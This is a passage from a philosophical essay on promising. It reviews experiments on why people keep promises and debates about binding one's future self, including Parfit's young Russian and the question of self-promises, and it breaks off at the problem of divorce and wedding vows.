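Players who had promised gave $7.08 on average with the reliable device and $6.48 with the unreliable one. Among players who had not promised, the device made no significant difference. Ederer and Stremitzer infer that people care about disappointing others' expectations mainly when they raised those expectations themselves by promising.

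This would explain why the two experiments seem to disagree. Omar's hopes were high because a stranger had made him a promise, so Ruth was not responsible for them. Vanberg showed that such expectations have little effect on people, but he didn't vary what Sam expected from Ruth's own promise. So his finding that promises matter apart from expectations is compatible with Ederer and Stremitzer's finding that expectations matter once someone has promised.

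But the effect of expectations was small. Players who had promised believed that their partners expected $7.18 with the reliable device and $1.28 with the unreliable one, yet they gave only 60 cents less with the unreliable one. Ederer and Stremitzer also asked each player what she would do with each device, which may have prompted some players to give different answers. They report that Mischkowski and others got similar results without asking anyone both questions. *Promises, expectations, and social cooperation* (Mischkowski, Stone and Stremitzer, 2019) identifies three motives for keeping promises, including a sense of duty that doesn't depend on what the promisee expects.

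Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and colleagues (*Promises, Expectations & Causation*, 2018) tried to vary both factors at once. They ran Vanberg's game with 192 students in Rome, but after the players had exchanged messages, they told them that the chance of a swap was either 25% or 75%. A promise gives less assurance if the person who made it will probably end up with another partner, and players who had received promises expected less when a swap was likely.

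These expectations didn't make people keep their promises. Promisors who still had the same partner rolled in 51% of cases when their partner expected more and 58% when their partner expected less, not a significant difference. So the experiment didn't support the explanation that Dufwenberg had helped to propose in 2006. Vanberg's explanation had more support, but only when a swap was likely. In that condition, promisors rolled in 58% of cases for the person they had promised and 28% for someone who held another player's promise. When a swap was unlikely, the figures were 51% and 47%, again not a significant difference. The 47% comes from only 47 decisions, so it is weak evidence.

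### Paying to keep one's word

In the trust game, a promise may also be a way of winning the other player's cooperation. Woike and Kanngiesser (2019), in *Most People Keep Their Word Rather Than Their Money*, designed a test without this complication. They offered American online workers either 5 cents, or 15 cents if they promised to give 5 back at the end of a survey. A worker who broke the promise ended up with 15 cents, one who kept it with 10, and one who refused to make it with 5.

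Of those who took the 15 cents, 95% repaid it if they had typed out "I promise" and 94% if they had only clicked on a promise. When the experimenters asked for the money back without mentioning a promise, 74% repaid it. In a control group, whose members could return money if they liked, 33% did.

Woike and Kanngiesser assigned workers to these groups at random, so the groups should have contained similar people at the start. Some workers avoided the promise by taking the 5 cents, and they may have been the ones who would have broken it, but there were too few of them to explain the result. Of all the workers who had the chance to type a promise, about three quarters repaid, compared with less than a third of the whole control group.

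Workers were somewhat less likely to keep their promises when the sums were larger. When they could take $2 and promise to return $1, 89% of those who understood the task kept their word, compared with 98% when the sums were a tenth as large. In a further experiment, nobody reminded the workers of their promises, and half of them had an excuse not to repay. These workers silently guessed a number from 0 to 9, and the experimenters told them to return nothing if it matched one that the computer drew. Only the worker knew whether it had matched, so she could keep the money without revealing that she had broken a promise. Few seem to have taken advantage of this. With and without the excuse, 73% of those who had promised repaid, compared with 34% of those who hadn't.

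These promises worked much better than the ready-made ones in *Broken Promises* (2008), which reports a trust game that Charness and Dufwenberg ran two years after their first. Players could send a bare promise or nothing, and they behaved much as if no messages had been possible. Woike and Kanngiesser point out that this experiment was smaller and that its players may have differed from those in the earlier one. The difference between the tasks may also matter, because the online workers got the larger sum in return for promising, so keeping all of it meant going back on a deal.

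The effect also appears outside online surveys. In *Promises on the go*, students in a German cafeteria received €4, and 63% of those who had promised to return at least half of it did so, although they faced no foreseeable penalty for keeping the money. In a control group, 22% returned money. In *Keeping them honest*, Kanngiesser, Sunderarajan and Woike (2021) found an effect in adolescents too, with promises reducing cheating.

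### From motives to reasons

A philosopher who says that Ruth has a duty because Sam expects her is making a claim about what she ought to do, not predicting what she will do. In Rome, even the group that kept its promises most often broke them in 42% of cases, but this doesn't show that its members had no duty to keep them. And the online workers who repaid might all have been following a rule they had no good reason to follow.

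Guilt doesn't settle the question either. Ederer and Stremitzer acknowledge that a philosopher might object to treating guilt aversion as a basic moral motive. People normally feel guilty about disappointing someone because they think it was wrong, so the guilt can't be what makes it wrong.

The experiments matter more where a theory relies on claims about what people want or believe. Vanberg's result, for example, is a problem for the crude view that expectations bind anyone who could disappoint them. It isn't a problem for Scanlon, because his Principle F applies to someone who has deliberately led another person to expect something, and Ruth did this to Sam, not to Omar.

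Promisees' low confidence is a bigger problem for Scanlon. In Ederer and Stremitzer's game, players who had received a promise expected, on average, about a third of the full payment if the device was reliable and their partner could pay. Woike and Kanngiesser asked other workers to estimate how many people had repaid after typing a promise. The average guess was 58%, but 95% had repaid. If promisees are often this doubtful, Principle F may not apply to many promises that people feel bound to keep. Scanlon could answer that promisors don't know how doubtful promisees are. Promisors in Ederer and Stremitzer's game believed that their partners expected nearly three quarters of the full payment, so they may have thought they had given the assurance that Principle F requires.

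The experiments also show that self-interest can't be the only reason people keep promises, since many participants kept ones they could have broken without risk to their reputations. Hume could accept this, because he thought moral feeling also supports the practice of promising, and every participant grew up in a society that already had it. Most of the workers who repaid after promising said they were following a norm or honouring an agreement. We would expect that answer whether they had learned a useful convention or recognised a duty that needs no convention, and an experiment on people who already know how to promise can't easily distinguish the two.

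Participants in these experiments also had to keep their promises soon after making them. A worker who promises to return 5 cents probably wants much the same things at the end of the survey as she did at the beginning. Ruth's wants are more likely to have changed, because in the four days since her promise she has had a bad night and a quarrel with Sam.

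## How can a person answer now for what a later self will do?

On Monday, Ruth can only affect whether she drives Sam to the airport on Friday. *Diachronic Agency* (2022) treats this as a general limit on human action. Nobody can act directly at a distance in time, so anyone who starts a long project depends on herself to take each later step when the time comes. Ruth could arrange for something to make her go on Friday, whatever she thinks by then, or she could give herself a reason to go and count on herself to act on it.

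### Ropes and reasons

The usual example of the first method is the Greek hero Ulysses, or Odysseus. He wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to tie him tighter if he begged them to let him go. The ropes worked because they held him whatever he wanted at the time.

In *Ethics, Law, and Self-Command*, Schelling describes when people need such measures. Someone knows that when she has to make a decision, her preferences will differ from those she has now, and she would choose differently if she could decide in advance. His examples include staying awake, panicking and spending on binges.

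Ruth's Friday morning fits this description. She could ask her sister to drag her out of bed, which would work much as the ropes did. She could also give Sam £200 to keep if she doesn't come, which would leave the choice to her but make staying in bed expensive. Her promise also leaves the choice to her, but her reason to get up is that she owes Sam the drive.

Ropes are more reliable than promises, but they hold a person just as tightly when circumstances change. If Ruth's neighbour collapses at a quarter to six, her promise doesn't stop her from taking him to hospital, and if Sam's brother offers to drive, Sam can release her. Bratman (2017) says in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* that Ulysses successfully manages himself over time but doesn't govern himself, because the ropes prevent it while the Sirens sing. Ruth does govern herself if she thinks about her promise on Friday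 and gets up because of it.

### An animal that may make promises

Friedrich Nietzsche thought that people had to learn to bind themselves in this second way. He opens the second essay of *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887) by asking how nature could breed an animal that may make promises. People forget easily, and Nietzsche considered this healthy because it makes room for new things. But to keep a promise, Ruth has to go on willing on Friday what she willed on Monday, despite everything that has happened in between. She also has to be regular enough to predict her own behaviour. Nietzsche believed that societies made people regular through long ages of custom and gruesome punishment, since people remember what hurts.

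He thought this training eventually produced someone who no longer needs it, whom he calls the sovereign individual. This person promises rarely and keeps his word whatever happens, because he is strong enough to. The story is speculative as history, and the promisee has little part in it. The sovereign individual is proud of his power over himself and despises people who lack it. If he left Sam on the doorstep, he would have failed by his own standards, but he might not think he owed Sam an apology.

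Hannah Arendt took up Nietzsche's idea in *The Human Condition* (1958) but gave other people a much larger role in it. She thinks human affairs are unpredictable because people can't guarantee today who they will be tomorrow, and because they act among others who are just as free, so nobody controls the consequences of their own actions. Promises partly remedy this by creating a few fixed points, such as six o'clock on Friday at Sam's door. Arendt warns that promises lose their power when people try to map out the whole future with them.

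Arendt thinks that keeping promises both depends on a stable identity and helps to maintain it. On this view, Ruth remains the same person from one day to the next partly by keeping her word, and she needs other people to recognise her as the one who gave it.

In *Oneself as Another* (1990), the French philosopher Paul Ricoeur explains how a person can answer for a later self by distinguishing two kinds of constancy, keeping the same character and keeping one's word. Suppose Ruth promises to drive Sam on Friday. She has always been an early riser who enjoys company, and when Friday comes she drives him because she is up anyway. Her character has stayed the same. Now suppose that by Friday she has become lazy and no longer likes Sam, but she drives him because she said she would. Her character has changed, but she has kept her word. On Ricoeur's account, Ruth is answerable because Sam is counting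 on her.

This describes well what Sam wants from Ruth, who needn't promise to stay fond of him or to like mornings. But it doesn't show that she can be sure of providing it. If she knows that people often break their word after they change, it is unclear how she can honestly give hers.

### Promising against the evidence

A couple are about to marry and promise each other lifelong fidelity. They know that many people break this promise. Suppose that three in ten people like the groom eventually do, and that he has no evidence that he is different. He seems to be in trouble:

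1. He promises sincerely only if he believes that he will be faithful.
2. He should believe this only if his evidence supports it.
3. His evidence suggests that there is a significant chance that he won't be.
4. So if he believes that he will be faithful, he is irrational, and if he doesn't, his promise is insincere.

Marušić (2013), in *Promising against the Evidence*, rejects step 2 for actions that are up to the person who promises. The groom can decide whether to be faithful, so he doesn't have to predict it. His reasons for being faithful, such as his love for the bride, therefore help determine whether he can rationally believe that he will be. He can rationally believe it even though an observer with the same evidence would have doubts.

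In *Prediction and Decision*, Hieronymi (2026) distinguishes predicting from deciding by the reasons a person uses. Someone can come to think that she will lose a game in either way. When she predicts that she will lose, she relies on evidence that this is likely, but when she decides to lose, perhaps to please a child, she relies on reasons for losing. Some philosophers would say instead that she takes up a different standpoint in each case, but Hieronymi thinks it is better to look at her reasons.

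Marušić's answer limits what people can promise. In *Evidence, Agency and Bad Faith*, an interview with 3:16 AM, he explains that nobody can commit herself to the impossible, because it isn't up to her. Resisting temptation may be extremely difficult, but someone who gives in still acts freely. Ruth might fail Sam by giving in to temptation or through something that isn't up to her. If she often switches off her alarm and goes back to sleep, she can decide not to do that on Friday. But if she often sleeps through the alarm, deciding not to won't help, so she should go by the evidence and buy a louder one.

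*Promising to Try* (2015) defends the opposing view, evidentialism about promises. It holds that when responsible people recognise a significant chance that they won't succeed, they typically promise only to try. Marušić had considered this option for someone thinking of promising to wait, and objected that it isn't clear what such a person would be committing himself to.

Whether the objection succeeds seems to depend on what might go wrong. If Ruth's car is unreliable, a promise to try is clear enough. She must leave in good time and do what she reasonably can if it breaks down. But if the groom promises to try to be faithful, it is hard to see how he could really try and still have an affair, so the bride may suspect he is preparing an excuse.

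Brinkerhoff (2021), in *The Promising Puzzle*, agrees with the evidentialists that people shouldn't promise against the evidence, but rejects step 3, arguing that a promisor's evidence often supports expecting success. The groom presumably has evidence about himself that the statistics leave out, including how he has behaved when tempted before. This evidence will help some grooms, though many people who later had affairs must also have known encouraging things about themselves when they married.

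Liberman's *Permissible Promise-Making Under Uncertainty* (2019) sets four conditions on a permissible promise. The promise must be for a morally permissible end and must not deceive anyone, and the promisor must make it in good faith and assess herself realistically. Liberman thinks uncertain promises can meet the first two conditions, but whether they meet the others depends on what the promisor is uncertain about. The main example is campaign promises. A candidate can promise to introduce a law even though the legislature might block it, because that is an external obstacle. But if she doubts she will have the strength to stand by her promise, making it is either unrealistic or in bad faith.

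The groom's doubts are of this second kind, so Liberman is strictest where Marušić is most permissive. Marušić seems right that the groom shouldn't treat his own infidelity as an accident that might happen to him. But the bride can't decide that he will be faithful. She has to judge whether to rely on him, and the statistics remain relevant to that judgment whatever he has decided. If he has particular reasons to doubt himself, he should tell her before she accepts his promise. Marušić's argument helps explain how a person can sincerely promise something difficult, but it doesn't justify hiding the difficulty from the person who will suffer if the promise is broken.

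This dispute is about when people may make promises, not about which promises bind them. An insincere or reckless promise can still create a duty. If the groom is tempted in ten years, he can't excuse himself by saying he should have known better than to promise.

### The young Russian

A person might also try to excuse himself from a promise by saying that he is no longer the person who made it. Parfit (1984) takes this idea seriously in *Reasons and Persons*. He argues for what he calls the Reductionist view, that being the same person over time consists in physical and psychological continuity, with no further fact such as the survival of a soul. The psychological connections between a person at two times include memories, lasting character traits, and intentions that she later carries out. These connections vary in number and strength, and where they are weak, Parfit finds it natural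 to speak of an earlier and a later self.

Parfit considers it defensible to claim that if Reductionism is true, past commitments never bind anyone, but equally defensible to deny this. He finds it more plausible that a commitment weakens as the psychological connections between the earlier and later self weaken. He applies the same reasoning to punishment. If a man of ninety who rightly holds the Nobel Peace Prize confesses that he injured a policeman in a drunken brawl at twenty, he may no longer deserve punishment for it.

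Parfit's argument doesn't help Ruth, because it is about promises that have to last for decades. She remembers Monday well, and one bad night and a quarrel have hardly changed her character.

A promise to help someone in the future involves the identity of both the promisor and the promisee, and Parfit points out that the two cases differ. The promisee can ask for a promise to help "you, and all of your later selves", since people can obviously promise to help others. It is harder for the promisor to promise that all her later selves will help, because it seems that people can commit only themselves.

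Parfit's main example concerns a change in the promisee. A young Russian in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and wants to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically. He can revoke it only with his wife's consent, and he asks her to promise not to consent, even if he later asks her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think that he has ceased to exist and that her husband is only his corrupted later self. She promises. In middle age, having lost his ideals, he asks her to let him revoke the document and says he releases her from her promise.

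Normally this would settle the matter, since the promisee can release the promisor. Although the young man asked her to ignore any later release, Parfit thinks that such a request can't take away his power to release her. He compares the young man to a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later contrary order. If the general then orders a retreat, the troops should retreat.

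There are exceptions when something clouds the promisee's judgment. If a smoker makes a friend promise never to give him cigarettes, he can't release her by begging for one. Ulysses' crew can ignore him for the same reason. But the middle-aged Russian is calm and in his right mind. According to Parfit, his wife can think he lacks the power to release her only if she thinks he is, in some sense, not the man she promised. She may believe she made her promise to the young man she loved, who no longer exists. Then nobody can release her, just as nobody could if she had promised a dying man to help his children.

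Parfit doesn't think this lets people escape their obligations whenever they like. If someone robs a bank in the morning and blames his past self in the afternoon, nobody has to believe him. The wife's way of speaking expresses a sincere belief about her husband, which she didn't choose because it suits her.

Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, argues that Parfit applies his principle to only one of the people it affects. If nobody can bind another self, the young man had no right to give away land that the middle-aged man would inherit. The wife has also had about twenty years to change, and if she is now a different self, her earlier self's promise doesn't bind her. If she has changed only partly, so has he, and since he still has many of his old memories and traits, he should keep some of his power to release her. Beck adds that her marriage rests on a promise too. If losing his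 ideals counts as the young man's death, she is his widow and no longer the wife whose consent the document requires.

Part of this can be answered. The middle-aged man has a claim to the estates only because he is the heir whom the family had in mind when he was young. He can't claim the land as the same person as the young man and then deny being that person to escape the document. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, also points out that if it makes sense to think that children inherit their parents' commitments, it makes sense to think that later selves inherit those of earlier selves. But if the wife inherits her earlier self's promise, it is hard to see why her husband doesn't inherit the power to release her from it. Beck's argument shows that Parfit can't use a change of self to cancel only the power of release.

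The case is also unusual because the person who wants to escape the plan is the one who received the promise. If the young man had instead promised the land to the peasants, only they could have released him, and he could not have cancelled their claim by losing interest in socialism. Someone who fears that his ideals will fade can do better than Parfit's Russian by giving the power of release to people who will still want what he wants now.

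Parfit could say that the man's duty to the peasants would still weaken as he changed. This is hard to accept from the peasants' side, because they may have planned their lives around the land and have no influence over whether he becomes a cynic. People often ask for promises because they know that others change, and a promise that weakened with every change would give the least protection after a large change, which is when they need it most.

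People also change for the better, which is some reason not to hold them to earlier promises. Bagchi argues in *Contract and the Problem of Fickle People* that the ability to revise one's values is morally valuable, and that voluntary obligations favour a person's older plans and values over her newer ones. Matsumura writes in *Binding Future Selves* that courts have refused to enforce certain agreements between intimates because they assume the later self needs protection from the earlier one's choices. A change of values can be a good reason for a promisee to release the promisor, and perhaps for a court not to force her to perform, but it doesn't follow that she had no duty or that she can end it without asking the promisee.

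### One life to lead

Korsgaard (1989), in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, accepts for the sake of argument that Parfit is right about the metaphysics, but denies that the metaphysics tells people how to think of themselves when they act. She begins with what makes someone a single person at one moment. Surgeons have sometimes cut the nerves that connect the two halves of a patient's brain, and in certain experiments the halves then work separately. If the halves of Ruth's brain disagreed about whether to get up, and each sent its own orders to her limbs, neither would get anything done. Because they share one body, they would have to reach a decision. Also, when Ruth deliberates, she thinks of herself as using reasons to choose between her desires, rather than waiting to see which is strongest.

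Korsgaard then extends this argument over time. Careers, friendships and even healthy habits make sense only for someone who will still be there later. To choose any of them, Ruth has to identify with the person who will carry them on. Korsgaard concludes that someone is one person because they have one life to lead, rather than the other way around. A self that existed only in the present could hardly do anything, since even a trivial action takes some time.

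Parfit compares a person to a nation, whose history we can divide into periods. Korsgaard instead compares a person to a state, which exists because its citizens have adopted a way of making decisions together. Her comparison suits promises well. A new government normally has to honour its predecessor's treaties, even if its voters dislike them, because other countries made those treaties with the state rather than with particular ministers. Likewise, Sam accepted a promise from Ruth herself, so it normally still binds her after her mood on Monday has passed.

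On Korsgaard's view, people can change drastically and remain the same person if they bring about the change themselves. If a surgeon altered the Russian's brain without his consent, his wife would have some reason to think of him as a different man. If he read, argued and concluded that the peasants would be worse off with the land, he would be the same man with a new opinion, and could release her from her promise. Parfit says only that his ideals faded, which could fall between the two. Korsgaard thinks beliefs a person has actively arrived at are more truly his own than beliefs that simply arose in him. So the wife should probably take her husband more seriously if he has reconsidered socialism than if he has just grown used to comfort.

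Korsgaard's argument is a strong reply to anyone who disowns an old promise. Ruth expects to be paid on Friday for the work she did on Monday, so she can hardly treat the promise she made on Monday as a stranger's. But the argument explains only why the promise is hers, not why she has to keep it. People give up careers and friendships without ceasing to be single agents, so the need to live one life doesn't show that Ruth must drive Sam.

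### Plans and promises

Bratman tries to explain why a person shouldn't drop her plans too easily. He set out his planning theory of intention in a 1987 book and has developed it since. Plans settle questions in advance so people don't have to keep reopening them. Once Ruth plans to drive Sam, she has to work out when to leave and whether she needs petrol, and she rules out a late party on Thursday. Bratman (2017), in *Rational Planning Agency*, argues that plans should be consistent, include the steps needed to carry them out, and be fairly stable over time. He thinks these norms reflect what it takes for a planner to govern her own life.

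Some philosophers suggest that a person keeps to her plans because her earlier and later selves strike a bargain. Bratman objects that Monday's self won't be around on Friday to respond if Friday's self breaks the deal. He prefers to compare the selves to people who act together. On Monday, Ruth intends her plan to last until Friday and lead her to drive then. On Friday, she intends to carry out Monday's plan, and she fits the remaining details to what she has already arranged. The closest comparison is with generations of builders working on one cathedral, since the earlier builders influence the later ones but the later ones can't influence them.

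Changing one's mind for no new reason is a problem because it weakens one's governance of one's own life over time. Bratman uses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a young man who must choose between staying with his mother and fighting for the Free French. As the young man sees it, neither choice is better, but they aren't equally good either, since an extra reason for one might still not make it the better choice. If he decides to stay, then reconsiders and decides to fight, each decision makes sense by itself, but he governs his life over time less than if he had stuck to the first.

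Temptation is a harder case. A woman resolves in the morning to have only one glass of wine at a party. She knows that at the party she will think it better to drink more, and that she will regret it afterwards if she does. To keep her resolution, she seems to have to act against her own judgment at the time. Bratman answers that she may also care about governing her own life over time. If she cares about this enough, it can change what she favours at the party, so that she sticks to one glass without acting against her judgment. He admits that other concerns will sometimes outweigh this one.

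Ruth could resist her bed in the same way. Bratman explains better than Korsgaard how she can keep her promise without feeling that Monday's self is forcing her. But her duty to Sam can't depend on how much she cares about governing her own life. If she cares very little, she may plan less well, but Sam has the same claim. She could also drop an ordinary plan for good reasons without consulting anyone.

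Liberman tries to derive promissory duties to others from this kind of self-management. On this theory, resolving to do something already commits a person to doing it, other things being equal, and a promise publicly expresses such a resolution, so the norms for resolutions determine the norms for promises. This would explain why Ruth is inconsistent if she promises and then does nothing. The theory has more trouble explaining why Sam can cancel her duty and she can't, since she can give up a resolution by herself.

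Molina (2023) argues in *Promises, Commitments, and the Nature of Obligation* that there is a case in between, which he calls a commitment, where a person takes on an obligation to someone else but keeps the power to release herself from it. If he is right, Ruth could have owed Sam the drive on Friday and still have been free to call it off on Thursday night. By promising, she gave Sam the power to release her. Bratman's objection to bargains between selves doesn't apply to Sam, because he will be on his doorstep at six on Friday, able to hold her to the promise or release her from it.

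## Can you make a promise to yourself?

At New Year, Ruth decides that she drinks too much and says to herself, "I promise I won't drink for a year." She tells no one else. People often make promises like this, hoping to commit a later self who may want something different. But Ruth is both promisor and promisee, and a promisee can release the promisor, so it isn't obvious that she has committed herself to anything.

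### Hobbes's argument

Thomas Hobbes gave the classic argument against binding oneself in *Leviathan* (1651), where he asks whether a sovereign has to obey his own laws. The sovereign can repeal any law that troubles him, so Hobbes thinks he was free of it all along: "he that is bound to himself only is not bound." Applied to Ruth, the argument goes like this:

1. If Ruth owes it only to herself not to drink, she can release herself whenever she likes.
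2. Anyone who can release herself from a duty whenever she likes is already free of it.
3. So if Ruth owes it only to herself not to drink, she has no duty not to drink.

Marcus Singer revived the argument in 1959. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself*, he thought someone in Ruth's position is only expressing a settled determination, and that calling it a promise is a figure of speech. Some examples support him. If Ruth promises herself a cake on Friday and forgets to buy it, she hasn't wronged anyone. She also can't make herself a lying promise, like the one Kant's borrower made to the lender, because she would know it was false. But people who go back to drinking often reproach themselves for breaking their word, and Singer has to explain this as another figure of speech.

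Many Kantians reject step 1 because they think nobody can waive certain duties to oneself, such as self-respect. Their view is less plausible for a duty that Ruth chose to take on. If she learns in June that a thyroid problem was ruining her sleep and that the wine had little to do with it, surely she can release herself from the promise. Defenders of self-promises therefore have more reason to attack step 2.

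### Release and breach

Rosati (2011), in *The Importance of Self-Promises*, argues that being able to release ourselves from promises to ourselves doesn't make them impossible. If Ruth promises to drive Sam to the airport, Sam could release her on a whim, but her promise binds her until he does. Rosati thinks a promise Ruth makes to herself likewise binds her until she releases herself. G. A. Cohen made a similar point about Hobbes's sovereign, who is subject to his own law until he repeals it.

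This shows that a duty can bind someone even though another person could cancel it at any moment. But Ruth may control her own whims, unlike Sam's. If a friend fills her glass at a party in March and she drinks it, has she broken her promise or released herself from it? Rosati considers this the real difficulty for self-promises, but thinks we can answer it.

Muñoz, in *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself*, also defends self-release, but he makes it very easy, since on his view choosing to do what a duty to oneself forbids normally waives the duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares such a duty to a fragile glass that turns to stone whenever something is about to hit it. Ruth would have a duty all year, but it would vanish each time she decided to have a drink. Paul Schofield objects that such a duty would not bind her.

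Self-blame would also be hard to explain. Schaab's *Binding Oneself* describes a painter who destroys his masterpiece because his contemptuous brother has ridiculed it, and afterwards blames himself. His self-blame makes little sense if he released himself by destroying the picture and never had a duty that gave him a reason to spare it.

Habib, in *Promises to the Self*, also rejects the usual view that nobody can make such promises. In one of his examples, a drinker promises himself that he will go sober and then backslides. It would be odd to tell this man that he didn't break his promise because he cancelled it by drinking. Habib's example of a sales manager is less convincing. She promises her team, including herself, that she will give $100 to next week's top seller. If she wins, she may owe herself $100, but she would be paying herself with her own money. If she gave the prize to the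 runner-up instead, the team might complain, but their complaint would be about her promise to them.

Muñoz compares duties to oneself with duties to very easygoing people. Suppose Ruth has promised to drive Sam to the airport, but knows he would let her off if she rang him. According to Muñoz, her promise then gives her a reason not to stay at home without ringing, but no reason to drive him. Schaab replies that the promise still binds her in the ordinary way. If she stays in bed without ringing, she has broken it, however easygoing Sam is.

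This seems right about Sam. To apply it to Ruth's promise to herself, we need a step that corresponds to ringing him and that she could fail to take before she drinks.

### What it takes to let oneself off

Yuliya Kanygina proposes that releasing oneself from a duty is like giving consent, which counts only if the person meets certain conditions. She compares two people who inject themselves with an experimental drug. A medical student does it out of bravado, while a leading scientist does it after carefully deciding that the possible discovery is worth the risk. In Kanygina's view, only the scientist releases herself from the duty not to harm herself, because her choice reflects commitments she endorses when she thinks about them.

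On this view, Ruth can't release herself at the party by thinking "one won't hurt", so if she drinks, she breaks her promise. She can release herself in June, when she thinks over what the doctor has told her. The same conditions seem to apply to other promisees, because if Sam were too drunk to know what he was saying, he couldn't release her either.

Schaab proposes that people owe some duties to themselves in a particular role, such as athlete or philosopher, and can waive them only from the point of view of that role. A philosopher who has to finish a paper can't release himself just because he would rather play video games, since that desire isn't part of his point of view as a philosopher. Ruth might owe it to herself as a swimmer to stay sober. Wanting to drink at a party wouldn't release her, but an injury that kept her out of the pool all year might.

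To show that such a duty could bind her, Schaab starts from a case that Schofield accepts and changes one feature at a time. Adapted to Ruth, the cases are:

1. Next December, Ruth will wish she had stayed sober, and from that later point of view she could demand it of herself in March. She can't release herself in March, because she doesn't yet occupy that point of view. Schofield thinks this duty binds her.
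2. December's Ruth can travel back to March and release her. The duty should still bind her until then, since people who owe things to others can also meet them and be let off.
3. December's Ruth can release her by telepathy. Only the means of communication has changed.
4. Ruth has both points of view in March. As a partygoer she wants a drink, as a swimmer she demands that she not have one, and only the swimmer can waive the demand.

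Schaab thinks that none of these changes could make the duty stop binding, so anyone who accepts the first case should accept the last. But the last change seems to matter. In the earlier cases, March's Ruth has to wait for December's Ruth to act, while in the last, the swimmer and the partygoer are one woman making one decision. She also has some control over how much swimming matters to her. If she stopped caring about it, she could presumably drop the promise, whereas her promise to Sam would still bind her even if she stopped caring about Sam.

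Schofield's own view has different problems. If Ruth had to treat her future self as another person, it might be wrong for her to have painful surgery next month to spare herself more pain later, because it is usually wrong to impose such a burden on one person to benefit another. Her future point of view also depends on what she does now. If she goes on drinking, by December she may no longer wish she had stopped.

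Kanygina and Schaab give Ruth an answer to Hobbes. If she can't release herself just because she feels like a drink, then she can't release herself whenever she likes, and step 1 is false in the sense Hobbes needs. But she can still reconsider whenever she is sober. Her promise to herself protects her much better against temptation than against a considered change of mind, whereas her promise to Sam binds her in both cases.

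### Why make such a promise?

Rosati thinks self-promises matter because people have an interest in effective authority over themselves. Ruth wants her decisions to determine what she does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rosati sees her as risking this authority, much as people risk their honour when they swear on it. If she drinks in March, she has failed to do what she decided and has also shown that her word has little authority over her.

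Ruth must have authority over her Friday morning before she can give any of it to Sam, but that doesn't make self-promises the basic kind of promise, because having authority over her own actions doesn't mean she owes them to herself. On Owens's account, Ruth's promise gives Sam the right to decide whether she must drive him. When she promises herself not to drink, the decision was already hers, and she hasn't given it to anyone.

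Jorah Dannenberg defends self-promises with Nietzsche's idea of a memory of the will. He thinks people make them to protect what they value, and can do so without distrusting themselves. Ruth might be confident that she can stop drinking and still promise herself to stop, because she values her clear-headed mornings and doesn't want to forget that during a busy year. This explains the point of her promise better than the idea that she is restraining a future self she expects to be tempted. But suppose that by autumn she has come to think, after careful reflection, that a glass of wine with friends is part of a good life. The promise would then protect a value she no longer holds, and nobody else could complain if she gave it up.

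Perhaps Ruth can give herself a new reason not to drink by committing herself. Ruth Chang holds that people can create reasons for themselves in this way, by an act of will. Schaab (2019), in *Commitment and the Second-Person Standpoint*, objects that Chang's account cannot by itself explain how a commitment can depend on the will and still have a claim on the person who made it. The objection is close to Hobbes's. If Ruth's will can create the reason, we need to know why her will can't also remove it.

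### Starting from resolutions

Singer treats self-promises as mere resolutions, which makes them sound unimportant. Liberman instead uses resolutions to explain why promises to other people bind. On this theory, someone who publicly expresses a resolution has to act on it even if she never made it, so insincere promises bind too. Liberman supports this by comparing promises to forgiveness. If Betty tells her wife Anna that she forgives her for forgetting their anniversary dinner, Betty should stop reproaching Anna, even if she didn't mean it.

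The most important claim for Ruth is that a resolution already commits the person who makes it. In Liberman's example, someone who always has pizza for lunch resolves to try a Thai restaurant, then goes to the pizzeria because ordering there is easier. If he had only felt like Thai food, this would have been fine. But he resolved to go because he wanted to try new things, and he has undermined that goal for no good reason. Learning that he was allergic to the food would have been a good reason to change his mind. Liberman considers the diner irrational but doesn't claim that he wronged anyone.

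Ruth's promise to herself would then commit her in much the same way. There is some dispute about why a person should stick to a resolution when she is tempted. *The Normative Power of Resolutions* discusses a gambler who gives in to temptation. It also discusses an answer, based on Bratman's work, that people who can't follow through on their intentions lose the benefits of long projects. Ruth certainly needs to be able to keep resolutions in general, but it is harder to show that she loses these benefits by having one glass in March, especially if she doesn't drink again until the following January.

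### What the promisee is owed

The main objection to Liberman's theory is that it leaves out what Ruth owes Sam. If she doesn't turn up on Friday, she has wronged him as well as undermined her own plans.

Liberman answers first that the theory has to explain only a weak duty, which other considerations, such as the harm to Sam, usually strengthen. To isolate the weak duty, Liberman imagines two strangers on a delayed plane. One promises the other to post a bad review of the airline, though he will never know whether she did and the review won't affect the airline's business. If she doesn't post it, she is slightly at fault.

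The second answer is that a promisor makes her resolution depend on the promisee's acceptance. Suppose someone secretly resolves to mow his elderly neighbour's lawn. If he drops the plan, he may be irrational, but he hasn't wronged his neighbour. If he has announced the plan, he should either mow the lawn or warn his neighbour that he won't. But if he said he would do it as long as the neighbour still wanted him to, a warning no longer seems enough, because he has made the plan depend on the neighbour's wishes. Liberman adds that it is disrespectful to make a plan conditional on someone's wishes and then ignore those wishes.

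But a condition doesn't create an obligation by itself. Someone who resolves to have a picnic if it is sunny doesn't owe the weather anything. Liberman can reply that the neighbour, unlike the weather, has interests, but the explanation would then rest mainly on respect for the neighbour, as Darwall's does, and less on the resolution. The condition also explains why the neighbour can call off the mowing, but not why the speaker can't.

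The gap is clearer in another case Liberman discusses, in which someone tells her personal trainer that she has resolved to lift weights with her five times a week if the trainer agrees, and the trainer does. This doesn't sound like a promise. Liberman's explanation is that both people have to understand that one is making a promise and the other is accepting it. That is plausible, but they must then understand a promise as more than a conditional resolution, and this additional element seems to give the promisee her claim.

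The theory works better when there is no promisee. It explains what is wrong with Ruth having a drink at the party without dividing her into someone who owes and someone who is owed.

### Wedding vows

Wedding vows are usually spoken to another person, but many people treat them as more than promises to a spouse. If they are promises, divorce presents a problem, which Brake, in *Is Divorce Promise-Breaking?*, sets out as three claims that are hard to accept together:

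1. Wedding vows are promises.
2. Breaking a promise is a serious moral wrong.
3. Divorce is not a serious moral wrong.

If both spouses want to divorce, they can release each other. The problem arises when one leaves and the other wants to stay married.

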